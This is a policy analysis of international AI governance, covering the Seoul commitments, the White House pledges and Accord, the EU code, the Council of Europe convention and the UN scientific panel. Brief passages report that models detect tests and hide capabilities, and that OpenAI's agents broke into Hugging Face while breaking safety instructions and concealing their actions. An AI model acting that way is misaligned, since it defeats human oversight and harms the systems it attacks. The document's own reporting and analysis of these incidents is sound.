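The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are more demanding and have named signatories. The British and South Korean governments announced them at the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies had signed, including most of the leading American developers, Mistral AI, Samsung, two organisations from the United Arab Emirates and China's Zhipu AI.

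In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024), each company promised to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them. It would check how close its models were to those thresholds and explain what it would do if a model crossed one. "In the extreme", it would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below the thresholds. Each company also promised to publish a safety framework covering these steps before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

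A promise to stop is a much clearer commitment than anything in the Hiroshima code. However, each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them. The text also allows companies to change their approach if they publicly explain why.

Four more companies joined the pledge after the summit, bringing the total to 20. In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, an index kept by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, listed frameworks from 12 of the 20. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six signatories had published nothing, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices such as phones. The pledge did not prompt all 12 frameworks, since Anthropic had published its first one in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit.

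In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, scored the commitments in each of the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the Canadian company Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that combined the best practices from across the 12 frameworks would have scored 54 per cent, so the low scores are not simply the result of impossible criteria.

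The results were especially poor on the central promise from Seoul. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, because most relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. Nine of the 12 scored zero on looking for kinds of risk they had not already listed. The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6 per cent. Stelling and colleagues assessed documents, and stress that a company's practice could be better or worse than its paperwork. But if a threshold has no measurable condition, it is unclear when the promise to stop applies, and nobody outside the company can tell when a model has crossed the threshold.

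Some frameworks also became weaker. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several places in its framework and dropped its commitment to have outsiders test the protections on its models. Google DeepMind removed the names of the internal bodies that oversee its framework. It also allowed itself to consider how much risk a model adds beyond that already posed by competitors' models, so one company's lower standards could give another a reason to relax its own.

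At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, companies made voluntary commitments to share insights from anonymised data on how people use AI and to improve testing across languages and cultures. Both could help countries that buy more AI than they build. Governments could have used the summit to tighten the earlier safety pledges, but the new commitments do not cover thresholds, outside checks or when to stop developing a model.

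Within days of the summit, Anthropic gave up its own commitment to pause. Its earlier policy had implied that it would stop developing or deploying a model if it could not keep the risks acceptable, but the version released on 24 February removed that language. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, gives the company's two main reasons. The first was that less careful developers would take the lead if Anthropic paused alone. The second was that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare a model dangerous, because doing so would trigger expensive precautions or a pause.

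In place of the commitment, Anthropic promised a public risk report every three to six months and a list of non-binding safety goals. Williams and Freund, who write for the research organisation GovAI, at first criticised the change but came to prefer it to a promise the company would not keep. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, because a footnote in the old policy allowed it to relax its precautions if competitors did not match them. They still worry that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their policies without publishing more in return.

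Anthropic explained its decision at length, as the Seoul commitments require. But the decision removed the part of its policy that matched the strongest Seoul promise, and no government or other signatory had the power to object. Anthropic's argument also implies that a promise to stop works only if competitors make it too. Companies have since proposed shared limits on capability and taken requests to the UN Security Council, but the Seoul commitments include no way to coordinate a pause.

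### Scores on the White House pledges

The most detailed study of whether companies keep voluntary promises concerns eight earlier commitments made to the White House. Seven companies made them in July 2023, eight more joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments overlap heavily with the Hiroshima code, covering testing, information sharing, security, watermarks and public reporting.

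*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording. For example, it split the commitment on securing model weights into three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. Two researchers independently scored all 16 companies, using only what each company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

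| Company | Share of indicators met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

The companies' average score was 53 per cent. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps to market them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement to share non-public information with the government. The average score for securing model weights was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero.

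A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company had kept a commitment, which doesn't prove that the company broke it. The companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, and there are good reasons to keep some security measures secret. High scores can also be misleading. Fourteen companies received full marks for watermarking, but many of them had nothing to watermark because they made no audio or image models. The wording of the commitments also made scoring difficult. It is hard to say what counts as "advancing privacy", so Wang and colleagues gave credit for any reasonable step, even if the company's other conduct worked against privacy.

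The study also can't show how much the pledges changed companies' behavior. Companies that were already careful may have been quicker to sign, and the first seven signatories did score higher on average than later ones. To isolate the pledges' effect, researchers would need to know what each company was doing before it signed. Wang and colleagues recommend that, about six months after making a commitment, companies publish a report on what they have done and what they changed because of it.

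### From voluntary code to law

Critics of voluntary codes can cite all of this evidence. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a company has kept a promise. A company that breaks one usually faces no fine, although American regulators can sometimes act if it has deceived consumers. Companies can also rewrite promises they find inconvenient. Wang and colleagues add that a public pledge can make a company appear to have taken significant action when it has changed nothing.

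Defenders can point to speed. The G7 went from opening talks to a finished code in about five months, while the Council of Europe's AI convention has still not entered into force more than two years after it opened for signature. A code can also involve companies directly, whereas a treaty binds states, which must then pass laws to bind companies. The Seoul commitments brought Zhipu AI into the same pledge as its American rivals, which no AI treaty has done, although Zhipu AI's missing framework makes this less significant.

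The best argument for codes is that they can prepare the way for law. Saeri and colleagues give the example of climate reporting. Companies at first disclosed their emissions in different ways. In 2017 an international task force recommended a common format, and regulators later based mandatory standards on it. After the United Kingdom required listed companies to publish their emissions every year, those companies cut their emissions by roughly 8 per cent compared with similar companies elsewhere in Europe, according to research that Saeri and colleagues cite. Because the cut followed the legal requirement, the example supports voluntary reporting mainly as a step towards compulsory reporting.

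Something similar has begun to happen with AI. A California law, SB-53, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. Such a law could also encourage companies to promise less. Anthropic now has a separate compliance document for its legal duties, which lets it state wider ambitions elsewhere without turning them into obligations.

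The EU has tied a code more closely to a statute. Its AI Act places legal duties on developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Because the Act states these duties in general terms, independent experts drafted a code of practice, published in July 2025, that sets out how to meet them. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, but the safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Developers covered by that chapter must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets specified criteria, so a regulator can examine the sort of document that companies promised in Seoul.

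Signing the code is voluntary and gives a company a recognised way to demonstrate compliance with the Act. A company that does not sign, or later withdraws, must demonstrate compliance by other means. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both remain subject to the Act, under which the European Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

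On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties, which include publishing a summary of the data used to train a model. Five days later the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, reported that it had found 39 summaries and believed another 20 were missing. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) also notes that many developers had recently submitted theirs, which suggests that the approaching deadline had some effect. A statute evidently does not guarantee compliance either, but the Commission can now pursue a missing summary as a possible breach of law, whereas a company that fails to publish its Seoul framework risks only embarrassment. It is too early to know how often the Commission will use its powers.

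### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, the United States tried an arrangement between these two models when companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the accord is a set of voluntary commitments and that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.

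Deadlines followed on 3 December. Six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026). The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

| Instrument | Outside check | If a company does not comply |
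|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code | None; the OECD publishes unverified reports | No penalty |
| Seoul commitments | None required; researchers compare published frameworks | No penalty |
| White House Accord | An auditor hired by the company | No penalty set by statute |
| EU code of practice | The EU's AI Office | The AI Act still applies, with fines |

An outside auditor would address the most obvious weakness of the Hiroshima and Seoul texts, but how much this adds will depend on what the auditor examines. Anthropic's earlier policy provided for an outside review about once a year, but the review covered only whether the company had followed its own procedures, not whether those procedures reduced the risk. The companies also have to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so the first auditors may start without agreed standards to audit against. The accord is between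 one government and companies based in its country, so it gives other governments no right to see what the auditors find.

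## The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the first binding international treaty on AI development and use. Unlike the White House Accord, it would bind governments, but it is not yet in force. It takes the present-harms approach, focusing mainly on discrimination, surveillance, threats to democracy and unfair decisions.

### How the text became weaker

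In 2019 the governments of the Council of Europe's 46 member states set up a committee to study whether an AI treaty was feasible. Its December 2020 report described two options. An ordinary convention would contain concrete duties and give rights to individuals, while a framework convention would set out broad principles and let each state decide how to apply them. The committee saw advantages in a framework because detailed rules might be premature, states would be more willing to accept general ones, and rigid rules might obstruct innovation. Vladislava Stoyanova, a legal scholar at Lund University, traces what followed in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Stoyanova, 2025).

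The EU and eleven states from outside the Council of Europe, including the United States, Japan and Canada, joined the negotiations. Representatives of 68 civil society and industry groups attended as observers, but the text was drafted in smaller, confidential meetings.

The published drafts show that protection shrank during the negotiations. The first, from June 2022, covered both public and private actors and gave people affected by an AI system the right to see relevant records, to have a human review the outcome and to know when they were dealing with a machine. The July 2023 draft dropped the direct coverage of companies and most of these rights, and the final text contains none of them as individual rights. Civil society groups blamed the involvement of states such as the United States. The charge is plausible, but as Stoyanova points out, governments' negotiating positions remain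 secret, so it is hard to establish who asked for what.

### What parties must do

Each party to the convention (a state, or the EU, that has agreed to be bound by it) must ensure that AI activities are consistent with human rights, from a system's design to its retirement (Council of Europe, 2024). It must also try to prevent people from using AI to undermine courts, elections and other democratic institutions. General principles such as equality, privacy, transparency and accountability guide how parties meet both duties.

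The convention requires each party to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, in proportion to how severe and likely the harm is. These measures must include monitoring and written records and, where appropriate, testing before a system's first use. Each party must also consider whether to ban uses of AI that it judges incompatible with human rights, and must have an independent body to oversee compliance.

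The convention's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) states that the treaty creates no new human rights and that parties may meet their obligations through laws they already have or through guidance without legal force. A country with strong laws on discrimination and data protection may therefore have little to change, though a country with weak ones could also argue that its existing laws are enough.

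Stoyanova argues that general wording does not make the duties weak, because parties must carry them out consistently with human rights law, which is already binding. The convention's principles could also help courts work out what that law requires of AI. The European Court of Human Rights often refers to other Council of Europe treaties when it interprets the European Convention on Human Rights.

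### A refused benefit

Suppose a welfare office uses software to assess claims for disability benefit. The software wrongly recommends rejecting a woman who qualifies, and the office turns her down. The convention would apply to the office because it is a public authority. It would still apply if the office had hired a private contractor to run the software.

She should have some protection before she makes a claim. The state's risk measures should lead the office to check how the software might affect disabled applicants, by testing it and consulting them where appropriate. The convention also requires parties to take due account of disabled people's specific needs.

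After the refusal, the state would have to make sure she could challenge it. The office would need to keep relevant information about the software and, where appropriate, give her enough of it to contest the decision. She would probably need to know at least that the office had used software and which facts about her had counted against her. She would also have to be able to complain to a competent authority, such as an ombudsman or an equality body. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, a remedy must be able to put the situation right directly. In her case that would presumably mean a new decision and any money the office owed her.

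The office would have to inform her only if the software could "significantly affect" human rights and at least "substantially informed" the decision, and each state decides what these phrases mean. If a caseworker had glanced at the software's recommendation before signing the refusal, the office might argue that a human had made the decision. She could ask for a qualified person to review her case, but only the explanatory report mentions human review, and that report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty.

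If the national authorities rejected her complaint, she could not appeal to any body under the convention. She might be able to go to the European Court of Human Rights, but only for a breach of the older European Convention on Human Rights.

### The choice over private companies

If a bank's software had refused the same woman a loan, her protection would depend much more on where she lived. Each party must "address" the risks from companies not acting for a public authority, either by applying the convention's main obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change it at any time.

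Overheid.nl lists three declarations. Norway will apply the main obligations to companies, and the EU will do so through its AI Act. Ukraine chose to take other appropriate measures but did not name any. The United Kingdom and the United States have not declared a choice and need not do so unless they ratify.

The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE), made up of members of national parliaments, objected to this arrangement before governments adopted the treaty. PACE had always wanted the treaty to cover companies. It urged member states to apply the treaty fully to them when ratifying, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*.

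The objection is strong. The convention does not oblige states to regulate companies in a particular way, although a treaty can do so. The explanatory report counts voluntary measures as a possible way to meet the obligation. A government could try to satisfy it with a code of conduct like the G7's, but would have to explain to the other parties how the code addressed the risks. The convention adds little in the EU, where the AI Act already binds companies. It would matter most in countries without such a law, which are also the most likely to choose the weaker option.

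### National security, defence and research

The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to AI activities that protect their national security interests, whether an intelligence agency or a company carries them out. National security activities must still respect international law, including human rights law, but the convention's requirements on risk assessment, remedies and oversight would not apply.

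The Council of Europe's explanatory report sets some limits on the national security exemption. The convention still covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake, and it covers systems built for both security and civilian purposes when they are used for civilian ones. However, the convention does not define national security, and a government that wanted to hide a surveillance programme would have a reason to use the label. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) proposed limiting the exemption.

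The convention also exempts research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The exemption protects ordinary laboratory work, but it also applies to much of the period when a company trains a frontier model and decides whether to release it.

### The Conference of the Parties

The convention's parties would send representatives to a Conference of the Parties to discuss how the treaty is working. They could recommend how to interpret it, propose changes, exchange information about AI risks, hold public hearings and help to settle disputes. The recommendations would not be binding. Meetings have no fixed timetable, but a majority of the parties can demand a meeting.

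Each party must report to the conference within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it has done to apply the treaty to public authorities and private companies. The treaty leaves the format and process for handling these reports to the conference's rules of procedure, which the conference must adopt by consensus within a year of the treaty's entry into force. The rules could allow the conference to question governments closely and bring in outside experts, but one government could block this by continuing to object.

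The committees that monitor the main UN human rights treaties provide a more demanding model. Their members are independent experts. A committee typically reads a state's report alongside submissions from campaign groups, questions the state's officials in public, and publishes its concerns and recommendations. Many committees can also consider complaints from individuals if the state concerned has accepted the procedure. The woman who was refused a benefit could use such a procedure, after trying the national courts, if the refusal violated a right in the relevant treaty. The committees have backlogs and cannot force states to comply, but their members do not answer to the governments under review. In the AI convention's conference, governments would review one another, and each would have a reason to be lenient because its own report would also be reviewed.

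### Ratification and status in December 2026

The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from Council of Europe member states. Overheid.nl's record of 23 October 2026 showed only one, from the EU, which is not a member and so does not count towards the three. The convention cannot enter into force until at least three months after the fifth ratification. Even if four states had ratified the day after that record, the earliest possible date would have been 1 February 2027.

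The EU signed on the first day, 5 September 2024, and took 20 months to ratify. The European Parliament gave its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). None of the EU's 27 member states has signed separately, so the 15 Council of Europe members that have signed, including Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine, are all outside the EU. The three ratifications will probably have to come from this group.

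The United Kingdom, another member of the group, also signed on the first day. The United States signed that day under President Biden and remains a signatory, but the Trump administration's opposition to global governance of AI makes ratification unlikely for now.

Two years is not unusually slow for a treaty. The Council of Europe's data protection convention opened for signature in January 1981 and entered into force only in 1985, but it eventually gained 55 parties, including nine non-member states. The AI convention's general wording should also stay relevant longer than a rule tied to a particular model or amount of compute.

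Delay still matters because the conference cannot begin its work until the treaty is in force. Countries that took no part in the negotiations, such as India and Nigeria, also cannot join until then, and even then they need an invitation that every existing party supports.

### Frontier AI and later protocols

For people worried about existential risk, the convention's most serious gap is that it contains nothing specific to frontier AI. It has no compute threshold, no list of dangerous capabilities and no point at which a developer must stop. Some of its general duties could still apply. A model that helped someone make a biological weapon would threaten the right to life, and parties must exchange information, as appropriate, about significant risks to human rights, including risks arising in research. The research exemption might not have covered the test in which OpenAI's agents broke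 into Hugging Face, if the test could have interfered with people's rights. But each government would have to decide for itself how these provisions apply, and could reasonably reach a different answer from its neighbours.

Defenders of the convention can reply that its broad wording allowed countries with very different legal systems to take part. There is some evidence for this, since five of the 11 non-member states that negotiated the text have signed it: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. But none of them has ratified it, so none is legally bound by it yet. Because the negotiations were confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether a stricter text would have driven these countries away.

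The other reply is that parties can add detail later. The preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues, and the drafters expected major changes to take the form of protocols, which are additional treaties attached to the convention. A protocol on frontier AI could require testing before release or set a compute threshold. States have used this method before, though sometimes slowly. The Council of Europe adopted a protocol to modernise its data protection convention in 2018, 37 years after that convention opened for signature.

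A frontier protocol would also need the countries where companies build the most capable models to join. China took no part in negotiating the convention. The United States has so far declined to ratify it, and the protocol would impose more detailed duties. Adding military AI would be even harder, because the Council of Europe's founding statute excludes national defence from its work.

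## The UN scientific panel and the climate-panel model

The Council of Europe's convention leaves each government to judge AI risks for itself, but a shared scientific assessment could bring their judgements closer together without binding any government. Climate policy has had one since 1990, when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published its first report. The UN set up an AI panel in 2025. People often call it an "IPCC for AI", though the two work quite differently.

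### How the climate panel works

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988. Its members are governments, but scientists write its reports. The scientists review published studies rather than doing new research for the IPCC, and they judge how strongly the evidence supports each conclusion.

A report takes several years and goes through these steps:

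1. Governments agree on an outline.
2. Governments and observer organisations nominate experts, and a bureau of scientists elected by the governments chooses the authors, who work unpaid.
3. The authors write a first draft, and outside experts comment on it.
4. The authors write a second draft, and both experts and governments comment. The authors have to respond to the comments, and the IPCC publishes the whole exchange.
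5. Governments meet to approve a short summary for policymakers, line by line. They have to reach consensus on the wording, and the authors check that it still matches the chapters underneath.

The IPCC is unusual because governments approve its summaries line by line, which makes it hard for them to dismiss a summary later. This approval takes time, and governments sometimes insist on softer wording. The IPCC completed its full assessments in 1990, 1995, 2001, 2007, 2014 and 2023. Its reports describe the likely results of different policies but do not tell governments which to choose.

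### Proposals for an AI version

In 2018 France and Canada planned an Intergovernmental Panel on AI modelled on the IPCC. The plan became the Global Partnership on AI, a smaller group of governments and experts. Several researchers supported the original idea. *International AI Institutions* describes a proposal by Kemp and colleagues for a panel that would measure and forecast progress in AI, with a full assessment every three years and quick reports on urgent questions.

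In 2023, Ian Bremmer, a political scientist, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, revived the idea of a global scientific body to advise governments on questions as basic as what AI is. They wanted it to be independent of national interests so that negotiators could rely on its reports. Two other proposals from that year went beyond reviewing research. Mulgan and colleagues designed a Global AI Observatory that would also keep a database of incidents and a register of the most important systems, and help countries draft laws. Bak-Coleman and colleagues wanted a panel on information technology in general, including search engines and social media, with enough influence to persuade companies to share data.

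In October 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened a group of outside experts, the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, came out in September 2024 as a "majority consensus" that no member had to endorse in full. The body recommended a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, a global fund and a small AI office within the UN. It did not recommend a standing agency with powers of verification and enforcement, though it thought states might need one if the risks became more serious. The same month, all UN member states committed to a panel and a dialogue in an agreement called the Global Digital Compact.

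### What resolution 79/325 created

The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, without a vote on 26 August 2025. The resolution created the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments, companies and civil society.

Panel members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest, according to the Global Solutions Initiative's *How to make the UN's AI modalities resolution count*. The resolution requires regional and gender balance and two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The members elected Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, as co-chairs.

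Guterres recommended the 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, and the General Assembly approved them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States objected to the panel's creation and asked for a recorded vote, although the resolution creating the panel had passed without one six months earlier, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The United States and Paraguay voted against the appointments, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The panel includes two American and two Chinese experts.

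The panel must publish an annual report and may add shorter thematic briefs. Like the IPCC, it assesses existing research. The resolution excludes military AI from its work, and the panel also treats chemical and biological misuse as outside its mandate when it involves the military. Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) raised the difficulty that much AI has both civilian and military uses.

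A UN office runs the panel's secretariat and depends on voluntary contributions, so the panel needs continued donations. Chatham House reported concerns that technology companies could be among the donors. The donors named in the panel's first report are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the philanthropic Omidyar Network Fund, none of them an AI developer.

### The first report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report in July. The report's central idea is an "evidence dilemma": governments need evidence before they act, but by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late.

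Much of the report is about how hard AI has become to measure. Models now score almost perfectly on many standard tests, and some can detect when they are being tested and hide what they can do. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own models. The panel also found no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems.

It documented how few organisations build the technology. In 2025, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable models, those in China 35, and those elsewhere 13. Private companies made 91 per cent of these models.

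The findings on benefits are more local. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes, and this saved people's sight because an existing care network could treat them. Elsewhere, language is a serious obstacle. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

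The panel counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, from laws to company codes, and found that people rarely measure whether they work. That fits the record of the Hiroshima code and the Seoul commitments. The panel also concluded that research cannot yet settle what AI will do to jobs. One study found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI had fallen by roughly 15 per cent relative to other workers, while Danish data showed almost no effect.

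The co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence, Tanner and colleagues report. The panel did not always keep to this rule. It wrote that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems, and that banning all use of generative AI by minors would conflict with its benefits in education and healthcare. Governments could fairly read both statements as advice. Guterres was much blunter when he launched the report, telling governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026).

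### The brief on AI agents

The panel's first thematic brief, published on 21 September, examined the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Researchers had warned that people could lose control of an AI system that had a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. Bengio said all three had now occurred together outside a laboratory.

According to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), the panel found that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked, which developers can fix. It was also concerned about a harder problem, that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. Safeguards designed today may therefore fail once agents understand them well enough to plan around them. The panel reviewed incident reporting and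 layered protections from aviation and medicine, but one of its members, Qinghua Lu, warned that these might not be enough for more capable agents.

### The Geneva Dialogue

The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. In *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reports delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants. Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never been in any discussion on AI. If so, the meeting included governments that the G7 and the earlier summits had left out.

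Its agenda covered the opportunities of AI, the divide between countries, human rights and oversight, and safety, which most groups other than governments had ranked first in the consultation. The EU's representative asked for a credible, independent scientific baseline. The United States took part only at working level, and its representative, Katie Strickland, stressed adoption and economic growth.

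Tanner and colleagues record mixed reactions from a group of policy experts who met two weeks later. Several saw the Geneva session as the first real chance for governments in the global South to influence AI governance, while others found the discussion abstract. The Dialogue's mandate allows only one more session, in New York in May 2027, whereas the panel's members serve until February 2029.

### Two reports with one chair

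The UN panel followed an earlier international attempt to assess AI. After the Bletchley summit of 2023, the British government backed a separate project, also chaired by Bengio, on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. The interim version, the *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI*, appeared in 2024. The first full edition of what is now the International AI Safety Report followed in January 2025, and the second in 2026.

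| | IPCC | UN panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Climate change, its effects and responses | Opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI | Capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI |
| Authors | Experts chosen by an elected bureau | 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly | Experts working under one chair |
| Timing | Full assessments five to nine years apart | Yearly, with briefs in between | About once a year |
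| Line-by-line approval by governments | Yes, for the summary | No | No |

Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion in which experts noted that the two AI reports largely agree, for example on biological risks, disruption to jobs and the lack of good ways to measure and reduce risks before release. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because Bengio leads one project and co-leads the other, and the UN panel cites the Safety Report for several of its main points, including that companies control the test data.

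The UN panel adds breadth in both membership and subject matter. Its members come from countries such as Burkina Faso, Uganda and Saint Kitts and Nevis, and it covers schools, farming and minority languages, which a report on the dangers of advanced models would have little reason to discuss. The Safety Report can cover its narrower subject in more depth, and it did not need the General Assembly to appoint its authors. Having both makes sense if they divide the work, but governments with few AI specialists may struggle to follow two series of reports.

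### Keeping up with the technology

The IPCC's timetable would not suit AI. Its last two full assessments came nine years apart, and researchers published the basic design of today's language models only about nine years ago. Even a yearly report goes out of date quickly. In July the UN's AI panel cited research showing that the length of software tasks AI can complete was doubling every four to seven months. By 20 November METR estimated the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

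The thematic briefs are the panel's best way to keep up with events. The brief on agents came out about two months after the break-in, soon enough for governments to use it in that week's debates at the General Assembly. But working quickly leaves less time for checking. IPCC authors answer two rounds of outside comments before they publish. The panel wrote its first report in three months and described it as a basis for wider consultation with outside experts. That seems a reasonable trade-off for a preliminary report, provided the consultation happens.

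Chatham House had a different concern, that UN institutions might be unable to respond to a sudden AI crisis. The panel can warn governments, but neither it nor an annual dialogue can organise an emergency response.

### Data that companies hold

In 2023, Bak-Coleman and colleagues raised the objection to an IPCC for digital technology that AI researchers often depend on the developers they are studying, whereas climate scientists can measure temperatures, ice and carbon dioxide without an oil company's permission. The UN scientific panel has since confirmed this problem, writing that government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share, so assurance of safety depends largely on the developers' goodwill.

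Researchers can partly get around the problem by testing released models themselves and by using the databases of AI incidents kept by the OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. EU law will also require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. These sources reveal little about models still in development. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped to secure the panel's creation, told Stokel-Walker that leading technology companies had called on governments to act together on safety but had "failed to show up in any meaningful ways" at UN discussions of AI.

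The panel could ask developers for specific data and publish their refusals, so that governments would at least know where the evidence is missing for commercial reasons. Governments would probably have to require disclosure by law to get the data itself.

### Unsettled science

Critics also doubt that AI research is ready for a consensus report. Roberts, cited in *International AI Institutions*, points out that almost two decades of international assessments came before the IPCC. Scientists also understood the basic physics of the greenhouse effect long before governments asked them to assess it, but nobody has a comparable theory of what a more capable AI model will do. *International AI Institutions* warns that a panel might provoke public quarrels among researchers instead of agreement.

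This objection is weaker than it first appears, because the IPCC did not start with a settled subject either. In its 1990 report, it expected that unequivocally detecting the enhanced greenhouse effect in observations would take another decade or more. Its early reports were useful partly because they separated what scientists knew from what they did not. The UN panel has a mandate to do the same, and its treatment of jobs is a good example. Disagreement becomes a bigger problem if governments expect a single estimate of something like the risk of losing control of AI, which the panel has no sound way to provide.

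### Whose panel it is

In July 2026 Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and colleagues argued in Tech Policy Press that the preliminary report does not establish the panel's independence. The panel had tried to show that it was independent. Each member promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. The panel had full discretion over the text, and the staff who helped draft it answered to the panel on content.

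But the UN is involved at every stage. The Secretary-General proposed the members, a UN office coordinates the secretariat, and staff from UN agencies served as rapporteurs. The report also starts from the premise that the UN is the foremost global forum for such risks. It calls a UN-based platform a "promising option" for talks between governments and developers, and suggests that the Global Fund on AI proposed by Guterres may help. A panel housed elsewhere might not have written those passages.

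The criticisms do not cast doubt on what the panel found about models, languages or jobs, since readers can check the studies it cites. The panel could answer much of the criticism by publishing its members' conflict-of-interest disclosures and its exchanges with outside reviewers. The United States, which objected to the panel before it had written anything, would be harder to win over.

Governments do not approve the panel's summary line by line, as they do with the IPCC's, so no government can weaken it. This makes the panel more independent than the IPCC in one respect, but it also means that no government has endorsed the findings. A minister who dislikes the report can ignore it without contradicting anything the country's own delegation approved.

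### Bridgetown

At the 2026 UN General Assembly, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). On 23 November, Barbados and the UN hosted a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. The day before, the panel had released a brief on capacity-building that encouraged countries to test AI systems in their own languages.

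At the close, Guterres asked UN member states to begin discussing a multilateral AI risk management framework. It would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and support for countries that could not otherwise apply it (allAfrica, 2026). He wanted states to develop it within a year, with credible and independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

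Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, agreed that an AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank. She also agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, and she wanted the switch to be a condition of sale.

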